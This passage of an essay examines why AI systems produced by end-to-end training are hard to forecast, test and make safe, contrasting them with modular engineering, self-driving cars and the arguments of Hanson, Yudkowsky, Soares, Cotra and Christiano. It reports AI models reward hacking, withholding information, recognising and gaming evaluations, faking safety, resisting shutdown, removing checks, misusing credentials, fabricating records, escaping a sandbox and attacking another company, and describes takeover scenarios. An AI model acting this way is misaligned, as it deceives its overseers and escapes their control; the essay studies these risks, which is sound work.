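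The success of that remedy helps developers, but it also shows that the results of training are somewhat harder to forecast. The extra line gave the model a very different character, even though the model did the same cheating and received the same rewards with or without it. A complete record of the rewarded actions would therefore not have been enough to predict the outcome. A forecaster would also have needed to know how the model interpreted those actions, which few people would have thought to ask until recently.

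Reward hacking itself looks easier to forecast. Barez and colleagues describe a study that followed models through post-training and predicted later hacking from measurements such as the reward model's uncertainty and the variety of the model's answers. Given one case that led to hacking and one that didn't, the method would rank them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers could use these predictions to decide where to look for hacking, but they would probably still need to check elsewhere.

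### What a checkpoint reveals about the final model

Developers who can't predict what a training run will produce can still test checkpoints during the run. This gives them weeks of notice at most, which is less than the third premise requires. The usefulness of these tests depends on how closely the checkpoint resembles the finished model.

Forecasts of broad abilities are often good. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces test scores with smoother measurements that tend to move with them, and extrapolates those measurements to later in the run. On one hard science exam, the average error was 3.5% on a normalised scale. The method also worked for some mathematics tests during post-training, the phase in which abilities tend to change most. However, it forecasts the substitute measurement, so it is useful only as long as the real score keeps following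 that measurement.

Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) trained the same language model designs repeatedly from different random starting points and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially from the rest. A company that trains its largest model only once cannot know beforehand whether that run will be one of the exceptions.

A checkpoint can also mislead because developers usually reduce the size of the training steps as a run proceeds, and much of the benefit comes late. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two versions of gradient descent, and the one that produced the clearly better final model overtook the other only about 80% of the way through, so anyone comparing them at the halfway point would have picked the wrong one. For the same reason, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run tends to look weaker than the final model from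 a shorter run, and a safety team may underestimate what the same network can do after a little more training.

Signals inside the network might give earlier warning, since some mechanisms form before the behaviour they support. But as Barez and colleagues point out, nearly all the evidence for this is retrospective, as it was for the network that learned modular addition. A forecaster has to recognise such a mechanism before seeing the behaviour it leads to.

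*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes one attempt to meet that standard. It forecasts when induction heads will appear in individual training runs and gives a range of uncertainty for each forecast. The researchers published the rules of their test before collecting the data. To count false alarms, they also created runs in which induction heads could not develop, either by removing the necessary data or by changing the architecture. They report that the method passed. This is the right kind of test, but induction heads are the best-understood mechanism in language models, and researchers knew what to look for years before they tried to forecast it.

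Dispositions are harder to predict from checkpoints. In Anthropic's experiment, misconduct appeared when the model learned to cheat, so a checkpoint from shortly before would have passed the tests that later ones failed. The researchers also gave a misaligned model ordinary safety training with prompts that resembled conversations, after which it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested that final version only by talking to it would have missed the misbehavior.

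## Why is a system without designed parts hard to test?

To show that an aircraft or a chemical plant is safe, engineers usually divide it into parts, test them and study how they fit together. They learn most of what they know about the whole this way, rather than by running it and watching for trouble. According to the fourth premise, nobody can test a system that came out of one training run part by part.

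A domestic water heater illustrates the method. The designers start from the accident they want to prevent, a burst tank, and derive a requirement for each part. The thermostat must cut the power at a set temperature, and a relief valve must open if the pressure still rises too high. The designers test each part against its own requirement. They also list the ways each part can fail (a sensor drifts, a switch sticks, a valve clogs) and work out how each failure would affect the rest of the heater. Finally, they combine the failures in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers at Bell Laboratories devised in the early 1960s for a missile launch system. The tree has the burst tank at the top and branches down to the failures of single parts. The tank bursts only if the heating stays on *and* the valve stays shut, and the heating stays on if the sensor drifts *or* the switch sticks.

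When either of two failures is enough to cause a problem, their probabilities roughly add up. If the sensor fails in 6 uses out of 10,000 and the switch in 4, the heating stays on about once in 1,000 uses. When both failures are needed, their probabilities multiply, as long as the failures are independent. The tank bursts only if the heating stays on and the valve sticks, so if the valve also sticks once in 1,000 uses, the tank bursts once in a million. Tens of thousands of trials on the separate parts would support that figure, whereas a direct test would take millions of trials on whole heaters.

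The multiplication is also the step where such calculations most often go wrong. Suppose hard water leaves scale on both the sensor and the valve, and this causes a tenth of each barrier's failures. The barriers then fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as the first calculation gave, although neither part has become less reliable.

Dividing a system also reduces the number of situations to test. If a program has five modules and each can meet 1,000 different cases, 5,000 tests cover them all. If each module's behaviour could depend on what the other four were doing, there would be 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, combinations to test, which would take a computer running a million tests a second about 32 years. The 5,000 tests are enough only if the modules affect one another solely in the ways their interfaces specify, and engineers need some further tests of the assembled program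 to check this.

All of this starts from a list of parts, which is one reason Hanson would leave most failure analysis until there is a concrete design.

### What end-to-end training removes

The engineer who trained one network on photographs of whole sums could no longer use the calculation that gave her the 98% figure. She might try to recover it by building the network from blocks, two for the digits and one for the addition, and training them together. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) explains why this isn't enough. Glasmachers regards dividing a problem as the core principle of engineering, and network designers follow it when they arrange the blocks. But training for one final score ignores the division. Nothing makes a block learn its intended role, or only that role, and it is hard to check afterwards whether it did.

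Glasmachers also expected end-to-end training to struggle with complicated systems. He stacked tiny modules that only had to pass on one of ten symbols unchanged. Each extra module made training take roughly ten times as long, and with five modules, eight out of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion steps, the limit he set. When he put four of the modules on top of a good digit reader, the whole network learned nothing. His forecast about capability was too pessimistic, since companies now train far larger networks end to end. His remark about roles has held up better, because a network's success at its task doesn't show whether a given block does the job its designer intended.

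In 2015, Google engineers described a related difficulty from their experience of running machine-learning products. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) points out that people use machine learning precisely when they can't express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic without relying on data. A full specification is therefore hard to write even for a single learned module. For example, an engineer training a digit classifier can require 99% accuracy on her labelled images, but she can't write down what makes an image a 7.

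Learned models also make interfaces less reliable. A model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter how much weight all the others should get. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and they apply it to training settings as well as data. For example, suppose one model always overestimates how many customers will visit a shop, and a second model, which orders the stock, learns to compensate. If somebody then corrects the first model, the second still compensates for the old error, so it orders too little and the shop runs out of stock. The systems they describe consisted of separate models, but the boundaries between the models did not contain the effects of a change. A single network trained end to end lacks even those boundaries. Interpretability research may supply some after training, though the nearest thing to one in a large model so far is the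 partial workspace in Claude.

It is harder to judge whether failures are independent when a system has no known parts. Sculley and colleagues note that combining several models often works because their errors are uncorrelated, and that improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors resemble those of the others. AI companies now depend on such combinations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. The layers add less protection if they tend to fail for the same reasons. A monitor that is itself a language model, trained on much the same text as the model it watches, may well miss the same things. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 uses and half of those failures have a shared cause,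 both fail together about once in 2,000 uses, only half as often as a single barrier fails.

The water heater comparison also understates the risk, because an AI agent can search for weak points in its barriers, whereas hard water doesn't search for the weak point in a valve. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that is good at getting past one barrier is probably good at getting past the next, so the barriers will tend to fail together when the model is most capable. OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment. This tests for the right kind of failure, but only against attackers as skilled as existing models.

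Lastly, test results for one separate part remain valid when other parts change. A manufacturer that switches to a new valve has to retest the valve and its connections, but not the thermostat. Retraining a network may change every parameter, and the old results then describe a model that is no longer in use. Automated tests are fairly easy to rerun, but repeating a careful study of the model's internal mechanisms may take months.

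### Fifty networks with the same score

A very small change in training can produce a different model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained fifty image-recognition networks with the same design, data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, such as the starting parameters. The networks performed nearly the same on the standard test, which used new photographs of the same kind as the training ones. They scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

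The researchers then tested the fifty networks on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs. The average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much as before. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best network would have recognised about a quarter of the pictures and the worst about a seventh. Testing any one network would have revealed the fall in the average, but the spread is a bigger problem for a tester because a result for one network may not hold for the next one from the same process. The researchers could not have used the standard test to choose the best network either, because its results barely correlated with those on the distorted pictures.

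More data improved accuracy but did not remove the spread in scores between versions. A larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, recognised 55.5% of the pixelated pictures. But on pictures with altered contrast, the scores of its thirty versions still varied about twenty times as much as on the standard test.

A more worrying example in the same study involves ten versions of a network for detecting eye disease, which differed only in the random start of their final training. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of them closely. For the four types of camera used in training, the two networks' probabilities matched the true frequency of disease about equally well. For a fifth type, which was not used in training, the networks differed markedly in how well their probabilities matched. A hospital that had tested one of these networks thoroughly on its own patients could still find that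 its probabilities became unreliable after the hospital bought a new type of camera.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on its test. They distinguish this from a more familiar fault, in which the training data contain a misleading pattern. For example, one skin-cancer network relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, so any network trained on those pictures would tend to learn to use them. With underspecification, the data don't determine which model training produces, and each model may fail in a different way.

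They propose stating what the model must do outside the standard test and designing "stress tests" that could reveal failures. This gives the whole system something like a specification, and their results suggest that training a model to meet such requirements need not reduce its accuracy on the standard test. But someone has to think of each condition to test, such as the fifth camera, and for language models there are many more conditions to think of.

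### Three thousand clean trials

A great advantage of testing the whole system is that testers don't need to know what its parts are. Suppose a model completes 3,000 tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials when there are no failures, and the rule works equally well for a valve, a surgeon or a neural network. Trained models are also unusually easy to test in this way, because a saved copy doesn't wear out or retain anything from the last trial, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once.

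A failure rate of 0.1% is still high for a widely used system. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers need three million trials without a failure. That is feasible for short questions but very expensive if each trial is a week of work by an agent.

The calculation also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. No number of pictures from the four known cameras would show how the system handles the fifth. Similarly, a test that lasts an hour can't catch a model that goes wrong only on the third day of a job. In July 2026, after incidents with a model that could work for long periods, OpenAI wrote that an evaluation is most useful if it matches the mix and length of tasks in real use.

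OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that no developer can test every situation. The company combines fixed sets of tests, observation of its models during training and use, and AI agents that search for failures using a large amount of computation. According to a Spanish-language news report, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up records without telling the user. The report also describes a case inside the company in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the order to include security notifications and switched them off. A tester is unlikely to have listed that failure in advance. Monitoring real use can reveal such failures, but only after they happen.

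### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic of clean trials is also valid only if a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. The deception came to light in 2015, after researchers had measured cars on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software deliberately, but a language model can become able to recognise a test as a by-product of training, because it has become good at noticing what kind of text it is reading.

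In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the output was probably going to a user or to an examiner. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In the families from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model always scored highest.

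These figures are best read as measuring how well a model can distinguish tests from real use when asked, since it may not make that distinction while working on a task. The records of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues also admit that nobody has checked whether models answer such questions honestly. They want companies to report these scores in their safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case is weaker if the system could tell that the evidence came from a test.

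Anthropic looks inside the model, as well as at what it writes, for signs that it recognizes a test. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found internal evidence linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic published very little about which way awareness shifted those choices, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because a safety engineer can do little with the 43% figure without that information.

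Experiments disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), special training cut the rate at which the o3 model withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that the model might also have got better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews further experiments. In one, reasoning about being tested made models act covertly less often, but in another, which used openly available models, it made little difference. In a third, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without ever mentioning that they were in a test, so a search for such remarks would have found nothing.

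The effect of telling a model that a task is part of a benchmark seems to have changed abruptly between two recent versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts, and in 53% when told in an extra line that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.2, the same line cut cheating from 34% to 7%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier trials, and calls the result very tentative.

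According to Infobae, a study OpenAI published in November 2026 found that six models respected warnings less often in a test than in similar cases from real programming work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of what most people fear. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They respected the warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because the warning itself then looked like the trick.

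The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the sample was small, at six models. Even so, the finding is a problem for testers. If recognition always made models look safer, they could treat a test score as an upper limit on safety, but they can't because the error can go in either direction. Tests remain useful for comparing models, since OpenAI found that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

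Researchers eventually found the code that Volkswagen's engine software used to recognise the test, because someone had written it as a distinct piece of the software, but a neural network has no equivalent place to look. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic accepted that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. The company is making its tests more realistic, and it plans to maintain parallel lines of argument so that its case for safety does not depend only on behaviour in tests.

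### Two ways to build a self-driving car

Companies have put both modular and end-to-end trained self-driving cars on public roads. In a typical modular car, one part turns the sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a second predicts where they will go, a third plans a path, and a fourth controls the steering and brakes. Engineers can test the first part on recordings of real streets to see whether it found every pedestrian within fifty metres. They can test the planner without a camera by feeding it invented lists of objects.

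An end-to-end car uses one trained network to turn images into a path or steering commands. Nvidia demonstrated a simple version in 2016, trained on less than a hundred hours of human driving. Its network learned to respond to the edges of the road although nobody had labelled them. Tesla moved its driver-assistance software to this approach in early 2024. The approach is attractive because reducing a scene to a list of objects, as a modular system does, discards information. For example, a driver may slow down because a child on the pavement is looking at a ball across the street, but a modular planner cannot do so unless somebody designed the list to include where children are looking.

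A fatal crash in 2018 shows both the weakness of modules and their main benefit. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept mispredicting her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms. The human operator was not watching the road.

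The accident came from several choices that worked badly together, rather than from a single broken part, and testing the modules separately had not prevented it. However, investigators could reconstruct it step by step because the modules had passed readable information to each other. Engineers could then change the delay or the tracking rule and test the change. After a similar crash with a purely end-to-end car, investigators would have the video and the steering record. Engineers could retrain the network on more scenes of this kind, but they could find out whether that had worked or had made something else worse only by testing the whole car again.

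The older safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, follows the logic of the water heater. Manufacturers identify hazards, derive requirements for each part, and may share a strict requirement between two parts only if those parts are sufficiently independent. The standard mainly covers malfunctions. A network that mistakes a pale lorry for the sky has not malfunctioned in that sense, since it is doing what training made it do. ISO 21448, published in 2022, therefore covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case for the whole vehicle without prescribing how to build it, and ISO added guidance on AI in road vehicles at the end of 2024. A developer can use an end-to-end network under all of these, but needs other evidence in place of tests on individual parts. In practice this means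 simulation, trials on closed tracks, many miles on the road, and often a simpler independent system that can override the network in an emergency.

Road deaths are so rare that counting them is a slow way to test whether a self-driving fleet is safe, as analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out in 2016. The United States has had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in recent years. By the rule of 3, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. Strictly speaking, the count starts again after a major software update. Companies therefore also count less serious crashes, which are much more frequent.

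Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the best published safety record. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, its own researchers found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than expected from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo said in late 2025 that it trains its main model end to end, but that the model still produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which the car can use to check a planned path. Tesla's figures are harder to interpret because most of them come from cars with a human supervising. In October 2025, American regulators opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports of traffic violations such as running red lights.

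The two approaches are hard to compare directly because Waymo also uses detailed maps and more kinds of sensor, and operates only in areas it has prepared. Still, its record suggests that a company can make a good case that a largely trained system is safe if it keeps some readable interfaces and gathers a great deal of evidence in a limited setting. Developers of general AI models would find each of these harder. Crashes are easy to count and can be compared with those of human drivers, but there is no agreed list of the accidents a general model could cause, and nobody knows all the settings in which it will be used.

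### Interacting parts, and people nobody can inspect

Designed parts may be worth less than safety engineers like to think, since modular systems can fail as Uber's did. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because its system, written entirely by people, still contained obsolete code. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one program supplied figures in imperial units to another that was written for metric ones, although each did its own calculation correctly. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that many serious accidents in complex systems happen without any part failing, and that fault trees encourage people to overlook such accidents.

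She is right about the accidents, and they are a serious problem for anyone who thinks modules alone would make an AI safe. But modules are still useful. Once NASA knew that the units didn't match, it had an exact description of the fault and could look for the same mistake in its other spacecraft. Designed parts help more after a failure than they do in preventing one, particularly in large software systems that no one person understands as a whole.

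Another objection is that people already trust things whose workings they can't inspect. Nobody can list the parts of a surgeon's judgment, for example, but hospitals assess surgeons tolerably well through examinations, supervised practice and records of results, all of which test the whole person.

Testing people works partly because they are broadly alike. A driving test lasts less than an hour and covers a few dozen situations, but the examiner can assume that a candidate who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a red coat. Long experience of human beings supports that assumption. The fifty image networks are a reason not to make it about trained systems, and we have no comparable experience with a new model that has unfamiliar abilities. People's mistakes are also partly independent. If one surgeon has a blind spot, most of her colleagues probably don't share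 it, whereas hundreds of thousands of copies of one model all have the same blind spot at the same time.

In some respects a model is easier to test than a surgeon. Developers can put a model through the same emergency 3,000 times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, or suppress one of its internal representations to see what it does without it. A hospital can't do either with a surgeon. The objection therefore succeeds for systems that do familiar work and can build up a record before much depends on them. It is much less convincing for a system that is far more capable than anything before it, because that record would not exist yet.

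Organisations don't rely only on judging people as wholes. A well-run company has one employee approve payments and another reconcile the bank statements, so a theft requires both to be dishonest. An auditor can check each job without understanding either person. This is the same reasoning as the heater's two barriers, and it has the same weakness, since the two employees may be friends and collude.

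## How much safety work can be done before the system exists?

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that if foom happens, nobody can do much once it has started, so the only chance to act comes before it. He also said that engineers can almost never do a useful failure analysis from an abstract description, because they need a particular plan to ask what follows if this strut breaks or that pipe bursts. If foom is coming, then, safety work would have to be done before the system exists, but the most useful kind can't begin until there is a design.

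A system whose structure appears only during training has no such design. Its developers know the architecture, the data and the training procedure in advance, but they can't tell from these which internal parts will form or how each might fail. This is the basis of the fifth premise, that engineers can prepare little before the system exists.

Hanson doesn't accept the dilemma himself, because he doubts foom. Without foom, developers will see how real systems fail while there is still time to respond, so the lack of a design is a reason to postpone safety work.

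### The case for waiting

Hanson wants a special reason to spend resources on safety now, because people who wait will know more about the problem and have more resources to spend on it. He imagines people in the year 1000 being asked to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have set up a field of study, but it would have had nothing useful to study. He thinks building a field makes sense only if it takes roughly as long as the time left until somebody needs it.

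Hanson's argument depends on how much of the progress comes in large lumps. Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If everything depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about 0.5% in the next year and 5% in the next decade, and Hanson agrees that this would justify doing something now. Suppose instead that AI needs 100 successive advances, each taking two years on average. The average wait is still 200 years, but if the delays are random and independent, short and long ones mostly cancel out. The total then has a standard deviation of 200/√100, or 20 years, so the chance of finishing within a decade is practically zero and there is no reason to hurry.

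The small standard deviation in the second calculation should be little comfort to someone who can't tell whether the average wait is 20 years or 200. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because experienced researchers saw how little their own specialities had advanced in twenty years. That estimate looks much too long now that AI agents can break out of a sandbox and attack another company's systems.

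He thinks some people, perhaps a hundred, should always be considering in general terms what could go wrong and whether it is time for others to join them. He fears that more people than that would wear out the public's attention, as space colonisation enthusiasts have done by announcing for fifty years that its time has come. He thinks most of the work should go into actual systems with actual faults. Current models already have such faults, including cheating on tests and withholding information from their users, so his argument now supports a good deal of safety work on them. It supports much less work on a far more capable successor, unless methods that succeed on current models will also succeed on that one.

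### Nowhere to write the goal

Some researchers hoped to escape the dilemma by designing the most important part first. They pictured an AI with a model of the world, a procedure for searching through possible actions, and a utility function, which is a formula that gives every outcome a score. For each action *a*, the program would calculate

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

the score U of each outcome *o* multiplied by the probability that the action leads to it, summed over all outcomes. It would then take the action with the highest total. In a program like this the goal is a known part. Engineers can write U, inspect it and prove things about it long before anyone knows how to build the rest.

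Designing an AI that accepts being shut down has proved difficult even in theory. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for finishing a job and 0 if someone switches it off. It can expect a higher score if it blocks the switch. If being switched off is worth 20 points, the robot will press the switch itself. If both outcomes are worth exactly 10, it has no reason to resist, but also no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown.

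For a trained network, even a perfect formula for the goal would not have been enough, because developers have no place in the network to put it. They can use it to calculate the loss or the reward, but it is then part of the training code and only scores the network's behavior. Yudkowsky argues that training on an exact loss function does not produce a network with that function as its goal. He adds that nobody has a general method for giving a network a chosen inner property or for verifying that it has one.

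A reward also depends on what reaches the sensors. If a robot gets a reward whenever a camera shows a tidy room, it can tidy the room or hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera. Both produce the same picture and the same reward, so the robot cannot learn to prefer tidying from the reward alone.

Yudkowsky's claim about inner properties was more accurate in 2022 than it is now. Researchers have since reduced a model's misbehaviour by weakening an internal direction associated with toxic speech. This gives them a little direct control, but they are still far from being able to write down a goal and know that the system has it.

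If a trained system has no separate goal component, designers have one less tool, but the case for alarm is also weaker. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that in many classic arguments, somebody plugs the wrong utility function into a powerful general intelligence. He thought systems trained by reinforcement learning looked more like collections of rules of thumb that tend to go with high reward. If a system has no separate goal, it is less clear that it will pursue a wrong one without limit. When the interviewers asked why this would make AI safer, Shah said he didn't know that it would, only that it made him less confident in the original arguments. That conclusion seems about right.

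### The first critical try

Developers who can't write a goal have to shape behaviour instead, and rely on that behaviour lasting as the system becomes more capable. *AGI Ruin* lists many reasons why Yudkowsky thinks it won't. His central idea is the "first critical try". He argues that developers can learn from a badly behaved AI while it is too weak to do more than limited harm, but that above some level of ability it kills everyone. Developers must therefore do all their training and testing at safe levels, but the results have to hold at dangerous ones.

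His standard of success is low. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend, is impossible. He says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

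To show why the lack of that textbook matters, he uses an example from ordinary machine learning. For decades, most neural networks applied an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid to each neuron's value. The curve's slope is never more than a quarter, so, ignoring the parameters, each layer passes back at most a quarter of the signal that training uses to correct the layers before it. After ten layers, less than a millionth remains. The function max(*x*, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, largely avoids this problem and works much better. The idea is very simple, yet the field took decades to find and adopt it. Researchers could take that long because a network that failed to learn did no harm.

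Yudkowsky gives several reasons why a safety method might work at a safe level of capability and then fail at a higher one. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, so an AI with no real chance of overpowering its developers has never had to choose whether to do so. Developers can build a toy version of that choice and train against the wrong answer, but he expects this to produce local patches that a much more intelligent system would break. He also expects a sharp gain in capability to bring out many problems at about the same time.

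One of these problems is that a system may behave well to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky guesses that this would first appear roughly midway through the problems of superintelligence. If he is right, about half of them would first appear after systems had started to hide what they were doing.

Yudkowsky has since said that he trusts neither a theoretical solution nor experiments on systems weak enough to be safe. He wants humanity to back away from building powerful AI and make people more intelligent before continuing. He and Hanson both doubt that anyone can do much useful safety work in advance, but Hanson concludes that researchers should wait until the systems exist, while Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should build them yet.

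### The sharp left turn

The best-known name for this kind of failure is the "sharp left turn", from Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). It happens when an AI begins to work well far outside the situations it trained on, in fields such as physics or bioengineering, but its good behaviour doesn't extend that far. The AI need not improve itself for this to happen. Soares points out that humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

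Soares imagines a team called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The team teaches a system to let certain characters remove it from a game, not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. This goes well, and the team decides that alignment was easy after all. Then the system's abilities spread to the real world, where it begins to avoid being shut down.

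He expects abilities to spread further than good behaviour because the world corrects mistakes about facts. A chemist who gets a reaction wrong will see the experiment fail, whether she wants to cure people or poison them. Many kinds of training therefore push a system towards the same accurate ways of thinking, but they don't push it towards one goal in the same way, since accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal.

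His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored our ancestors only for passing on their genes. They evolved hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough in the conditions of the time. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't make it their overriding aim, but kept enjoying good food and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

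Soares admits that most of the evidence he expects to get before the turn has already arrived, so people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. He says that an AI giving good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a turn, though he can't say which levels. He deserves credit for spelling this out, but it means that several years of well-behaved models would barely count against his theory, which is a good reason not to be very confident in it.

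### Alex passes every test

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* comes closest of the three 2022 arguments to the single-run scenario. In it, an imaginary company, Magma, trains a network called Alex from scratch in "one giant training run". Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate a person using a computer. Finally, it learns by reinforcement on many different tasks, with rewards partly from human judges. By the end of the run, Alex can do a scientist's desk work, and Magma uses many copies of it for research.

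Cotra assumes that a company, Magma, trains the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce powerful AI, and that Magma takes only sensible but obvious precautions against a takeover. When the model, Alex, misbehaves, the staff train it on examples chosen to discourage the fault, then test it on held-out cases. Eventually they can't devise a test that Alex fails.

Human judges make mistakes, so a deceitful answer sometimes earns a higher reward than an honest one. By this stage Alex understands its graders well enough to tailor its answers to their views. Training therefore favours appearing safe over being safe, and the two can't be told apart in the laboratory. Once Alex's copies are changing the world faster than people can follow, taking control may serve its aims better than pleasing the judges. If an early attempt fails and Magma responds with a large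 penalty, Alex may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

Cotra says she does not expect things to happen this way. She thinks it more likely that progress will be slower, that different models will specialise, and that companies will train large models continuously for years, with no clear line between using one model and training the next. She chose the scenario because it is easy to explain, and believes most of the reasoning applies to more realistic ones.

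Parts of the Magma story have turned up in experiments. Models can often tell a test from real use. Anthropic let one model learn to cheat, and after safety training it behaved well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent, much as happens at Magma. However, the researchers found this because they tested the model in both settings. Real developers also take precautions that Magma doesn't, such as looking inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. Nobody has shown that a model will keep up a deception through every test its developers can think of, and the rest of the story depends on that.

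### Practice before the critical try

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Researchers can already build small models that show alignment failures, and they can work toward interpretability standards that they can't yet meet.

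He thinks AI could disempower humanity in an abrupt coup, and that no current plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision. He thinks the greater difficulty is institutional, because companies can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, and nothing will force them to solve it in time.

Christiano had also answered people who want a concrete design before they start. Powerful AI may be "prosaic", meaning that developers build it with roughly the present techniques and no new idea about how intelligence works. In that case it makes little sense to wait for the design, because we may already know what it looks like. If nobody can do useful work now, that is bad news, since building the system might not teach developers anything that makes the problem easier.

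In Hanson's terms, developers have a plan of the procedure that will produce the network, though not of the finished network itself, and they can check that plan for possible failures. They can ask what happens if the human judges make the same mistake every time, or if a task can be passed by cheating, and then test it on an existing model. This approach would lose much of its value if powerful AI came from a different method, such as the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects.

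Christiano also objects to the picture of a leap from safe to dangerous levels of ability, because no foreseeable way of building AI requires developers to train a weak system and then rely on it after a drastic increase in intelligence. They keep training the system as its ability grows. Suppose a safety method has a 95% chance of surviving each of twenty small increases in ability. If nobody checks it along the way, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving all twenty. If developers test it after every increase and can repair what has broken, they may recover from a failure. Gradual progress helps only because it leaves time for those repairs, which a single leap of the same total size would not.

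One reply to the guess that half of the problems will appear after systems start to deceive is that researchers can study deception now, in weak models. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, because people will already have lost. If they solve it, they will be able to see the later problems and study those too.

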